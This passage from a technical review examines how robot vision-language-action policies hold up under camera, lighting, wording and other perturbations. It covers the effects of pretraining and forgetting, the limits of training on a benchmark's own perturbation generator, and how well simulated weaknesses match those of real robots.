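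They trained two versions of π0 on BridgeV2, a dataset of demonstrations with the WidowX arm. One started from the released checkpoint, which had robot pretraining. The other started from PaliGemma, so it kept the image-text pretraining but learned all its robot skills from BridgeV2. The table gives the share of episodes in which each version came close to the right object, then the share in which it succeeded:

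| Tasks | With robot pretraining (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimplerEnv tasks | 99.0 / 47.6 | 100 / 68.1 |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8 / 49.3 | 91.3 / 66.3 |
| Unfamiliar object and destination | 84.7 / 21.5 | 91.3 / 75.7 |
| Distractors | 82.9 / 25.2 | 84.7 / 25.2 |
| Instruction that needs common sense | 89.5 / 26.4 | 93.7 / 41.3 |
| Common sense and distractors | 38.9 / 10.6 | 55.0 / 14.7 |
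| Average over the suite | 84.5 / 30.4 | 89.5 / 48.9 |

Both versions usually find the right object but often fail afterwards. New objects are only part of the difficulty, since the policies generally grasp a Coke can more often than a carrot, even though BridgeV2 contains carrots and no Coke cans. Changing only the destination can shift the grasping rate by up to 40 points, although the robot has to pick up the same object in the same way.

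The measure of intention is lenient, because it counts a gripper that only passes the right object as correct. The original scenes contain only the objects needed for the task, so the gripper has little else to approach. When a toy rabbit stands nearby and the instruction asks for the rabbit's favourite vegetable instead of the carrot, the policies go for the wrong object much more often. Having more objects to approach may also explain why LIBERO-Para, where one scene contains several targets, finds mostly planning failures.

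Octo, which isn't built on a VLM, approaches the right object in only 32% to 42% of episodes. This suggests that image-text pretraining helps a robot find its target, but Octo is also smaller and wasn't fine-tuned on BridgeV2, which could explain the difference too.

Robot pretraining seems to do harm here, since the version without it succeeds more often by 18.5 points on average. It is already 20.5 points ahead on the original tasks, however, so most of its lead is ordinary skill. Three kinds of rewording lower the two versions' success rates by almost the same number of points:

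| Change to the instruction | With robot pretraining (points) | Without (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different verb | −9.0 | −10.1 |
| Object described by appearance | −16.7 | −18.4 |
| Added negation about other objects | −24.3 | −24.0 |

In contrast, Xia and colleagues found that pretraining improved results on the four original WidowX tasks by about six points when it changed the whole network. Fang and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how well their fine-tuning suited the released checkpoint, rather than a general drawback of robot pretraining.

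### How fine-tuning erases pretrained abilities

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a network only for producing the right motions on the robot data. Let θ be the network's weights and L_robot(θ) its error on those motions. Training changes θ in whatever way reduces L_robot, even if the change ruins the network's ability to recognize a traffic sign. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Co-training instead minimizes

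L_robot(θ) + λ L_web(θ),

where L_web is the error on image-text tasks and λ sets its weight, so forgetting the traffic sign now has a cost. Freezing the VLM prevents forgetting by leaving its weights out of the update.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on robot data alone reduced its score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of visual question answering data didn't prevent the decline. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers, though it may still be able to recognize the objects.

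*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with the VLM it started from to show which knowledge was lost. OpenVLA does much worse in nearly every category, especially traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, and retains only its knowledge of colour. The paper's explanation is that robot data seldom involve the other categories, while colour helps a robot find objects.

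Co-training is the usual remedy, but *Actions as Language* (2025) argues that it does not remove the underlying mismatch between web data and robot data, and that finding a good mixture of the two takes a lot of resources. In INT-ACT, the co-trained policy Magma has success rates of about 30% without perturbations. Changing the verb in the instruction lowers its success by only 2.1 points, but describing the object by its appearance lowers it by 10.1 points, and adding a negation lowers it by 13.5.

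*MAPS* (2025) traces much of the failure to generalize to action fine-tuning and recommends keeping parts of the VLM close to their original state. Yet protecting the VLM isn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues tested this with new instructions in a simulated pick-and-place task:

| Training method | New objects (%) | New containers (%) | New objects and surroundings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM and action expert together | 56 | 66 | 34 |
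| VLM protected | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Action expert first, VLM protected | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Action expert first, then both together | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Protecting the VLM barely affects performance with new objects and hurts it with new containers. Training the action expert first, which also helped with LIBERO-PRO's new goals, improves results in every column, even if the VLM changes later. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained action expert learns visual shortcuts and sends misleading corrections back into the VLM. Large-scale data still matter, because the same two-step method does worse on new objects and surroundings when it uses only the task's own demonstrations.

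This account could explain the noise results in VLAFlow. The version without robot pretraining succeeds in only 58.3% of noisy episodes, compared with 81.9% for the version that kept the VLM frozen during pretraining. Both versions start fine-tuning with an intact VLM, so preserving it until then can't be the whole reason for the difference. The frozen version also starts fine-tuning with a pretrained action expert, which may do less damage to the VLM. Measuring how far the VLM's weights and image features move during fine-tuning in each version would test this.

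Some abilities that seem lost may still be present in a form the policy can't use. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) studies policies that learn tasks one after another and points out that a policy can remember old tasks yet lose robustness to unfamiliar conditions. It finds that the network's internal representations of unfamiliar inputs are misaligned with those of familiar ones, so a readout trained on familiar inputs fails on unfamiliar ones. If the representations still contain the useful information, realigning them might restore robustness without repeating the pretraining, much as adjusting the visual features restores performance after a camera move.

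## Training on perturbed data and its effect on what scores mean

The most direct way to prepare a policy for a moved camera is to fine-tune it on demonstrations with moved cameras. This works well for the changes in the training data, but there is little evidence that it helps with others. It also changes what a benchmark score means, since a policy can then score well because it was trained on the same kinds of change as in the test.

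### Domain randomization

The practice is older than the benchmarks. In domain randomization, developers vary the simulator at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one setting. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as textures, lamp positions and masses, and θ for the policy's weights. Ordinary training minimizes the error L(θ, ξ₀) at one fixed setting ξ₀. Domain randomization minimizes the average error

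E[L(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where p is a distribution of settings that the developers choose.

Training on perturbed data was originally meant to make networks trained in simulation work in the real world. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin et al., 2017) describes a network trained to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The images looked unrealistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The idea is that if the training images vary enough, the network can handle real images as another variation.

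A policy can learn to ignore a random tabletop texture because the texture doesn't change the right action. Random physics is harder to handle because a single image doesn't reveal it, so a policy without memory can only learn actions that compromise across the range of physics it was trained on. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI (2019) gave its policy a memory, which let it infer the current physics from how the hand had moved. Most VLAs in perturbation benchmarks have no such memory.

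### How LIBERO-Plus built its training set

Fei and colleagues also used the LIBERO-Plus generator to make training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and collected 4,000 runs each for changes in background, lighting, camera, wording and image noise, and 2,400 with added objects. More than 20,000 of the 22,400 runs remained after filtering.

The training variants use camera angles 5° away from those in the test, textures and extra objects that don't overlap with the test's, and different image noise settings. The test therefore mostly repeats the kinds of change seen in training, with new values. The 5° gap is also small. Even without this training, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 85% of LIBERO-RIG episodes after the scene camera moves by 10°.

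Replaying recorded actions limits what the data can contain. The four suites have about 2,000 original demonstrations, so each recorded motion appears about ten times on average, in scenes that look different. A replay succeeds only if the recorded motion still solves the task. The training set leaves out moved targets and new starting poses, although the test includes both.

### What the extra training improved

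Fei and colleagues fine-tuned the all-suites version of OpenVLA-OFT on this data, which produced the checkpoint that LIBERO-RIG calls OFT-Plus. The model's overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which accounts for about half of the overall gain.

Success on perturbed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, and the gain may not come from the perturbed scenes. The ordinary OpenVLA-OFT checkpoints, each trained on one suite, score 31.9% on this axis without any of the new data. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, because the all-suites version was not trained for the same extra time on standard demonstrations as a comparison.

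Two later papers trained other policies on the LIBERO-Plus set. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, tested a policy in which one network chooses a coarse direction of motion and another fills in the exact movement. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *See What Matters*, trained π0.5. Each cell gives the success rate without the perturbed data, then with it. The π0.5 figures are averages of its four suite scores:

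| Axis | In the training set? | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites (%) | Libra-VLA (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | yes | 55.6 / 92.8 | 68.9 / 94.5 | 66.4 / 93.8 |
| Image noise | yes | 78.6 / 89.3 | 86.3 / 93.7 | 88.4 / 94.0 |
| Background | yes | 91.0 / 93.9 | 93.4 / 94.3 | 94.7 / 96.2 |
| Lighting | yes | 92.7 / 94.9 | 97.9 / 95.3 | 93.3 / 94.5 |
| Wording | yes | 81.0 / 85.8 | 92.7 / 83.2 | 87.3 / 79.8 |
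| Layout | added objects only | 68.7 / 77.6 | 77.5 / 75.3 | 87.3 / 85.5 |
| Starting pose | no | 21.7 / 30.3 | 48.8 / 41.8 | 78.6 / 70.2 |
| Overall | | 67.9 / 79.5 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 84.1 / 87.0 |

All three policies gain at least 25 points on camera perturbations, but Libra-VLA and π0.5 lose 7 and 8 points, respectively, on new starting poses. π0.5 gets worse in every suite, by amounts ranging from half a point on Goal to 13.5 points on Object and Long. Thousands of extra demonstrations from the standard starting pose may have made the policies more dependent on starting there.

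The losses on reworded instructions are harder to explain, because the training data include them. The rewording in training may differ in style from the test's, but neither paper isolates the cause. The comparison for each policy is between single checkpoints, so chance in training may explain some of the smaller differences.

The overall gain is also much smaller for the two policies that started with higher scores. Libra-VLA and π0.5 gain about three points each, compared with almost 12 for OpenVLA-OFT.

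### Little transfer to other axes

LIBERO-RIG is an independent test of OFT-Plus because Cui and colleagues designed its perturbations separately. OFT-Plus scores 19.7 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera moves, 16.6 points higher when it turns, and 4.8 points higher when its field of view changes. On the other eight axes, the two models' scores differ by at most two points.

The camera gains show that OFT-Plus learned more than the particular views in LIBERO-Plus. The smaller gain on field of view may be a side effect of training with cameras at different distances, since moving a camera closer enlarges the objects much as a narrower lens does.

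Cui and colleagues conclude that visual training doesn't help with faults that leave the images unchanged. This is true of their results, but the limit seems to be wider. OFT-Plus also gains nothing meaningful when the wrist camera is twisted, the robot base is shifted or the table is raised, all of which change the images. The axes that improved were the ones that training covered, or ones very similar to them.

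They also tried training directly on hardware changes, in a pilot before they finalized the benchmark's design. They replayed LIBERO demonstrations with randomly chosen camera set-ups and mixed these replays into OpenVLA-OFT's fine-tuning data. One version gave the replays a weight of 0.4, and a second gave them 0.3 and included more of the long tasks.

| Version | Average retention | Clean success on LIBERO-Long (%) |
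|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT without the replays | 0.79 | – |
| Replay weight 0.4 | 0.76 | 69 |
| Replay weight 0.3, more long tasks | about 0.71 | 85 |

The version with more replays became much more robust to camera changes on the Spatial and Object suites, where the replayed demonstrations came from. But it got worse at the long tasks, which Cui and colleagues attribute to those tasks' small share of the training mix. Adding more long tasks restored part of that skill but erased most of the camera gains. Neither version improved on latent faults.

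The pilot varied only the cameras, so it doesn't show what training with rotated action frames or weak motors would achieve. It also used fewer axes and episodes than the final benchmark. Clean success in LIBERO-RIG was 97.0% for OFT-Plus, compared with 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, so perturbed training doesn't always reduce clean success.

In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs under 17 perturbations of the images, instructions, environment and actions, and found that existing methods for visual robustness didn't help with the other types. Their method, RobustVLA, trains a policy to give the same actions when its input changes but the task doesn't, and also trains it against the action errors that would hurt its performance most. Training on every perturbation equally would be wasteful, so an algorithm keeps estimating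 which one does the most harm and chooses it more often.

Across the 17 perturbations, RobustVLA improved on its baselines by 12.6 points with π0 and 10.4 with OpenVLA. Covering this many perturbations is valuable, but gains on those also used in training aren't evidence of transfer to new ones. Training a policy to keep its actions the same is also right only for changes like lighting or paraphrased instructions, because the same actions would miss a target that had moved.

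### LIBERO-Plus scores through late 2026

The table separates policies fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO from those also trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Several of these policies were also pretrained on robot data. One of the two scores for π0.5 without training on perturbed data comes from *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Fine-tuning data | Policy | Source | Overall (%) | Camera (%) | Starting pose (%) |
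|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Standard | π0 | Fei and colleagues | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| Standard | π0.5 | Shen and colleagues | 65.0 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| Standard | OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| Standard | Qwen3-VL policy that predicts future images' features | Ma and colleagues | 76.2 | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| Standard | Libra-VLA | Wei and colleagues | 79.5 | 68.9 | 48.8 |
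| Standard | ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| Standard | π0.5 | Feng and colleagues | 84.1 | 66.4 | 78.6 |
| Perturbed | π0 | Wei and colleagues | 67.4 | 79.6 | 21.1 |
| Perturbed | π0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 75.7 | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| Perturbed | OFT-Plus | Fei and colleagues | 79.5 | 92.8 | 30.3 |
| Perturbed | Libra-VLA | Wei and colleagues | 82.3 | 94.5 | 41.8 |
| Perturbed | π0.5 | Feng and colleagues | 87.0 | 93.8 | 70.2 |

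In the original 2025 results, the best score without training on perturbed data was OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* reported that ABot-M0, also without such training, succeeded on 8,027 of 10,030 variants (80.0%), slightly more than OFT-Plus achieved with it. TBD-VLA had also reached 83.0% without perturbed data.

ABot-M0 and OFT-Plus have almost the same overall score but very different weaknesses. OFT-Plus scores 27 points higher with moved cameras, and ABot-M0 scores 30 points higher from new starting poses. Someone choosing between them would need to know which change the robot is more likely to face.

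Perturbed training still helps most with camera changes, but a change in model design can close part of that gap. Feng and colleagues built a module that reduces the image information reaching the rest of π0.5 from 256 tokens to 32, taken from places in the image that the module learns to choose. Without perturbed data, this raised success under camera changes from 66% to 77%. But success with new starting poses fell from 79% to 67%, perhaps because 32 tokens are too few to show the whole arm.

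The two scores for π0.5 without perturbed training differ by 19 points, although its clean scores in the two papers are close, at 95.1% and 96.7%. π0.5 scores lower in Wei and colleagues' tests after perturbed training than in Feng and colleagues' tests without it. The two teams probably fine-tuned or evaluated the policy differently. The effect of such differences can be larger than the benefit of perturbed training, so comparisons are safest between policies in the same paper.

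### When the test supplies the training data

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people optimize for it. LIBERO-Plus is vulnerable to this because the same generator supplies both the test and a training set. If a policy was trained on that set, its score mostly measures how well it learned the benchmark's listed perturbations, and is much weaker evidence about how it handles other perturbations.

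OFT-Plus scores almost 12 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than it did before the extra training, but it averages 77.3% success on LIBERO-RIG's eight axes other than the scene-camera ones, compared with 77.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0 averages 77.9% on those eight axes, despite scoring only 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus. That 53.6% may be unusually low because of the set-up, but OFT-Plus's 26-point lead over π0 on LIBERO-Plus is still not a sign of general robustness.

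Even for policies trained without perturbed data, it's unclear how well a LIBERO-Plus score predicts robustness to other changes. OpenVLA-OFT scores 16 points higher than π0 on LIBERO-Plus but no better on the eight LIBERO-RIG axes. NORA is far behind them on both benchmarks, but it also has a lower clean success rate. Checking this properly would require testing more policies on both benchmarks, all trained without perturbed data.

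Results on RoboTwin 2.0 also show how much the training data can change the apparent difficulty of a test. The Qwen3-VL policy that Ma and colleagues list as trained only on clean scenes had a success rate in randomized scenes about a quarter of its rate in clean ones. In *RoboSeed*, ABot-M0 with a Qwen3-VL model was trained on both clean and randomized demonstrations, and it succeeded in 83.7% of clean episodes and 83.9% of randomized ones. The policies differ in other ways too, but because the second had trained on randomized scenes, its steady score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. *RoboSeed* notes that its randomized scores don't establish generalization from clean training.

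There is a good reply to this criticism. Someone who installs robots in factories knows that cameras get bumped, and training for bumped cameras is sensible engineering. If a robot spends a share w of its time under the listed changes and the rest under others, the benefit of perturbed training is

w · Δ_listed + (1 − w) · Δ_other,

where each Δ is the change in success rate. As a rough illustration, take OFT-Plus's gain of 11.6 points on LIBERO-Plus for the listed changes and its loss of 0.2 points on the eight LIBERO-RIG axes for the others. With w = 0.5, the robot succeeds in about 5.7% more of its attempts, which is a substantial improvement. The training is worth doing even though it doesn't make the policy robust in general.

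The objection is therefore to how people read the score, and the overall average is easy to misread. New starting poses make up only 15% of LIBERO-Plus variants, so a policy that solved only 30% of those and 95% of the rest would still score about 85%.

### Held-out axes and disclosure

One remedy is to leave some kinds of change out of training. A team could train on six of LIBERO-Plus's seven axes, test on the seventh, and repeat until each axis has been left out once. The average over the seven tests would measure transfer directly, but it would require seven training runs. The LIBERO-Plus training set already allows one such test because it leaves out starting poses, and two of the three policies in the comparison above got worse on them.

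A held-out axis tests transfer only if it differs enough from the trained ones. Training at different camera distances may have taught OFT-Plus much of what it needed to handle changes in field of view, so its gain on that axis may not show transfer to a new one. Moved targets would be a stricter test for a policy trained on altered images, because they require a new motion.

Benchmark developers could also keep some axes secret and run submitted policies themselves. This would prevent teams from training directly on the test, though they could still learn from repeated submissions which designs happen to score well. Replacing the secret axes from time to time would limit that.

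Disclosure takes much less work. Wei and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both report results with and without perturbed training data separately, but *ΔWAM* doesn't make clear whether its training data included perturbed scenes. A leaderboard could require every entry to state its fine-tuning data, any random changes to training images and the sources of its pretraining data. Pretraining sources matter because they can also include many camera positions. *RoboSeed* proposes that each release include dataset versions, code, random seeds and training settings, which would cover most of this.

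New tests can also reveal differences between policies that familiar tests miss. *ELMO* (2026) introduces a policy that learns to divide a task into phases such as reaching and grasping, and reports that it beats comparable methods by 9.6 points on LIBERO-Plus without training on perturbed data. Its developers also built a benchmark called Blocks, designed so that a policy can't guess the task from the layout of the scene. ELMO succeeds in 38.6% of episodes on Blocks, and every other policy tested succeeds in less than 5%. Because the same team built both the policy and the benchmark, results from other teams would be more convincing.

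## Whether simulated weaknesses match those of real robots

Developers use simulation both to choose between policies and to find out which changes a policy can't handle, and a simulator may be reliable for only one of these purposes. Suppose that on a real robot, policy A succeeds in 80% of episodes under new lighting and 40% after a camera move, while policy B succeeds in 60% and 20%. In simulation, A succeeds in 40% under new lighting and 80% after a camera move, while B succeeds in 20% and 60%. A developer using this simulator would correctly choose A, but would then try to make it more robust to lighting when the real robot has more trouble with camera moves.

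### Does simulation rank policies correctly?

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, also called SimplerEnv, to test policies trained on real robot data. SIMPLER puts a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copies the objects' textures from photographs. It also tunes the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until recorded commands move the arm much as they moved the real one.

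The table gives results for picking up a Coke can. It covers RT-1, a Google policy, at three stages of training, and two related policies, RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

| Policy | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0 | 71.0 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7 | 78.7 | 0.054 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3 | 85.7 | 0.067 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0 | 56.7 | 0 |
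| Octo-Base | 29.3 | 17.0 | 0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3 | 2.7 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation r measures how close the pairs of real and simulated rates come to a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Here it is 0.98, mainly because four policies are much better than the other two. Among those four, r is only 0.62. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when real success rates are similar.

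Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the N policies. If d is the difference between a policy's real and simulated ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)).

The simulator swaps first and third place, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. Spearman's ρ depends only on rank, so this swap lowers it by the same amount whether the two policies perform almost equally or very differently.

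Li and colleagues' own measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), accounts for the size of the gap. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages over the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

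In the example it is (0.067 + 0.054 + 0.067)/6, or 0.031. The errors are small in practice too, since a developer who chose the policy that ranked highest in simulation would get a real-world success rate only 6.7 percentage points below that of the best policy.

Li and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056, averaged over three tasks on this robot. But good agreement for one set of policies doesn't guarantee it for another. *AutoEval* (2025) found that the policy Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot.

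Yang and colleagues report that results on RoboLab's 120 tasks correlate with results on real-world benchmarks, which supports using RoboLab to compare policies. In their abstract, they also propose simulation as a proxy for how performance depends on external factors. A correlation between overall scores can't establish that simulation is a reliable proxy for this. For example, displacing the wrist camera does more harm than displacing the scene camera in RoboLab, but the correlation can't confirm that the same is true for real robots.

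Many comparisons also pool results across policies and tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because rank statistics are unstable with only four methods per task. But some tasks are easier than others both in simulation and in reality, and this alone can produce a high correlation between simulated and real results, even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task.

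### COLOSSEUM's 3D-printed copy

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four COLOSSEUM tasks with 3D-printed objects: fitting a piece onto a square peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces. They printed objects in two alternative colours, textures and sizes, and used two sets of table mats and wallpapers. They also moved and recalibrated the front camera, lit the scene with a colour-changing spotlight and added distractor objects.

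The comparison uses two separately trained PerAct policies. One learned from five real demonstrations per task, and the other learned the same tasks in simulation. Each had three runs of ten episodes per condition, and their success rates without perturbations differed by 6.67 percentage points.

Pumacay and colleagues then calculated R² separately for each axis, using success rates on individual tasks as the data points. R², the square of the Pearson correlation, is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The reported average is 0.614. R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 on seven axes, including lighting, distractors and table colour, but only 0.46 to 0.52 for camera position, table texture and the colour of the handled object.

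Those ten axes must average at least 0.68, so other axes lowered the overall average. If the overall average covers all twelve axes that Pumacay and colleagues reproduced on the real robot, the remaining two (the texture and size of the handled object) average less than 0.3.

A high R² for lighting means that the tasks on which the policy handles new lighting well in simulation tend to be the ones on which it does so in reality. Lighting could still do more or less harm in reality than in simulation, and every perturbation could have an R² of 0.9 even if the simulator ranked them by harm in completely the wrong order.

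There are also few data points. The text counts each run on each task as a point, which would give 12 per axis, but the figure caption describes one run per task, which would give four. For unrelated, normally distributed data, the expected R² is 1/(n − 1), or 0.33 with four points and 0.09 with twelve. The twelve points also wouldn't be independent, because three come from each task. The average R² of 0.614 is probably better than chance, but having so few points makes it weaker evidence than it appears.

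The average success rates are a better measure of how much harm each change does. The two policies' rates differed by less than five points under changes to lighting, table colour, table texture, distractors and the handled object's texture. The real policy's success rate fell by 82.6% when the handled object had a new colour and rose by 4.34% when it had a new size, though one or two episodes could account for that rise. Colour was also among the most harmful changes in simulation, but PerAct lost only about 30% of its successes to it across all 20 simulated tasks. The real policy was trained on far fewer demonstrations and tasks, so the simulator may not be the cause of this gap.

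### Colosseum V2's 35 comparisons

Morgan and colleagues repeated five one-armed tasks on a real robot. They trained an ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task and tested it under seven conditions: no perturbation, new colours for the handled object, background, table or lighting, a new size for the handled object, and no instruction. They ran 20 real trials for each of the 35 combinations of task and condition.

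Across the 35 points, R² is 0.49, so about half the variation is unexplained. The fitted line, with success in per cent, is

simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1.

The simulator therefore overestimates success rates on average, especially in hard cases. The line gives a simulated rate of about 32% when the real rate is 20%, and about 84% when it is 80%. Because the comparison pools five tasks, some of the agreement between simulated and real rates could come from differences between the tasks.

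Morgan and colleagues also compare retention, which differs by an average of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and reality. If that average includes the clean condition, where the difference is zero by definition, the average for the six perturbations alone is about 14 points.

With an error of that size, simulation can still distinguish a harmless change from a devastating one, but it could easily rank two changes in the wrong order if their effects differ by ten points. One of the six comparisons is also an easy test, because ACT seems not to use its instruction in simulation, so removing the instruction should have almost no effect in either setting.

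### Testing the order of perturbations directly

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of which changes matter. They put two versions of RT-1 through five changes in SIMPLER and compared the results with Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests. One version had seen randomly altered images in training (augmentation) and the other had not. The table gives the average size of the change in success, in percentage points:

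| Change | Without augmentation, simulated | Without augmentation, real | With augmentation, simulated | With augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

Without augmentation, perturbations rank in the same order by their effect on success in simulation and reality. With augmentation, lighting and distractors switch places in the simulated ranking, though their real effects differ by only about four points. Simulation predicts the sizes of the effects less reliably than their order. Without augmentation, a new table texture changed the success rate by 39 points in reality but only 14 in simulation.

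The simulated figures show the size of each change in success but not its direction, so the small effects aren't necessarily harmful. On the simulated Coke can task, new lighting raised the success rate of the version without augmentation from 92% to 96%. When the task was to move one object near another, the "distractor" test removed objects, because the normal scene already contained some. The results therefore support the claim that camera pose matters most and that table texture can matter a lot, but they don't support a precise order for the other three changes.

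Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from the simulator, where Octo-Base had been unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76.0% to 52.0%. The drops are similar in percentage points, but RT-1-X still succeeded about two thirds as often as before. This is good evidence for the simulator because arm colour was not among the five changes in the earlier comparison.

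### REALM's 15 perturbations

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) imitates the robot set-up of the DROID dataset and tests policies trained on real recordings. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers adjusted 14 values for the friction and inertia of its joints. They then ran π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 on seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations, in both simulation and reality.

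Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes. They scored how far the robot got, for example whether it reached, grasped and lifted the object, rather than counting only full successes. They report a strong Pearson correlation and a low MMRV, both overall and under individual perturbations, with p-values below 0.001. Because the same policies ran in both settings, differences in training don't affect the result, as they may in COLOSSEUM. But a high correlation under each perturbation mainly shows that the simulator orders policies and tasks well. Comparing the perturbations with each other would require the real and simulated drop in performance for each.

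REALM's full ranking of 15 perturbations comes from simulation alone. To measure the effect of perturbation p, Sedlacek and colleagues take the average progress r of each model m on each task t, with and without p, and calculate

RMSD(p) = √( average over m and t of (r with p − r without p)² ).

An unfamiliar object has the largest effect, followed by a new object pose and added distractors. A new camera view ranks eighth, object mass eleventh, lighting fourteenth, and blur with altered contrast last. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so the ranking reflects the size of each effect, not strictly its harm. For example, a new camera view sometimes improved the progress of both π0 and π0-FAST.

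Chance also inflates the measure, because each average covers only 25 episodes. If progress varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.4, two averages would typically differ by about 0.4 × √(2/25), or 0.11, even if the perturbation did nothing. REALM's purely visual perturbations all have an RMSD of at least 0.12, but the mildest ones may still have very little real effect.

### Is lighting harmful on real robots?

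Lighting is among the most harmful changes in COLOSSEUM's simulation but the second least harmful in REALM's. In real tests of RT-1, lighting changed success by only four to eight points, which agrees better with REALM. In COLOSSEUM's real tests, however, Pumacay and colleagues saw coloured light change how objects looked enough to reduce success.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the policies were trained very differently. COLOSSEUM's real-robot PerAct policy learned from 20 demonstrations in total. RT-1 and the REALM policies learned from large collections of real recordings, and Sedlacek and colleagues suggest that DROID's visual variety and the pretrained vision-language models both make lighting changes less harmful. A difference between two rankings is evidence of simulator error only if the policies and the perturbations are the same.

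The effect of distractors also varies. They are among the most harmful changes in COLOSSEUM's simulation and the third most harmful in REALM's, but they changed RT-1's success rate on real robots by only 8 to 11 points. A distractor's position probably matters as much as its presence. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 failed most attempts when a look-alike took the target's usual place, both in simulation and on a real arm.

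Simulated and real weaknesses match most clearly for camera changes. Besides RT-1's large losses, CamVLA reports that an ordinary π0 succeeded less than half as often after a 15° camera rotation, both in simulation and on a real arm. The simulated and real tasks weren't matched, so the results can't be used to measure the simulator's error, but the weakness is clearly not an artefact of simulated images.

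### Shadows, highlights and partial realism

A simulator can misrepresent a policy's weaknesses even before anyone applies a perturbation. If the policy learned from real images, the simulated ones already look different from its training data. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two details that simulators often get wrong, specular highlights and shadows, and introduces VISER, a benchmark that renders both more realistically.

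In a task of putting an eggplant into a pot, the robot always grasped the eggplant. In simulation, it got the eggplant into the pot in only 10% of attempts when the pot had no specular highlights (the bright reflections on shiny surfaces) and in 90% when it had them, compared with 100% on the real robot. Zhu and colleagues suggest that highlights help the policy recognize the pot's hollow shape.

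Shadows affected a task of putting a spoon on a towel:

| Setting | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulation without shadows | 12 |
| Simulation with hard shadows | 0 |
| Simulation with soft shadows | 49 |
| Real robot | 42 |

Adding shadows therefore helps only if they look realistic, and sharp shadows are worse than none. A simulated shadow test can also cause a large drop in a policy's performance that wouldn't occur in an ordinary room. Policies fine-tuned in the simulator, such as most of those tested on LIBERO, have learned its style of shadow, so this mismatch doesn't affect their simulated scores. But it makes it harder to predict how they would respond to real shadows.

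Zhu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92 between results in VISER and on real robots. This figure averages the correlations for two policies, Octo (0.9988 across four tasks) and OpenVLA (0.85 across five). On the same tasks, SIMPLER's correlations were 0.89 for Octo and −0.27 for OpenVLA. The improvement for OpenVLA is large, but it is in predicting which tasks a policy can do, not which perturbations it withstands.

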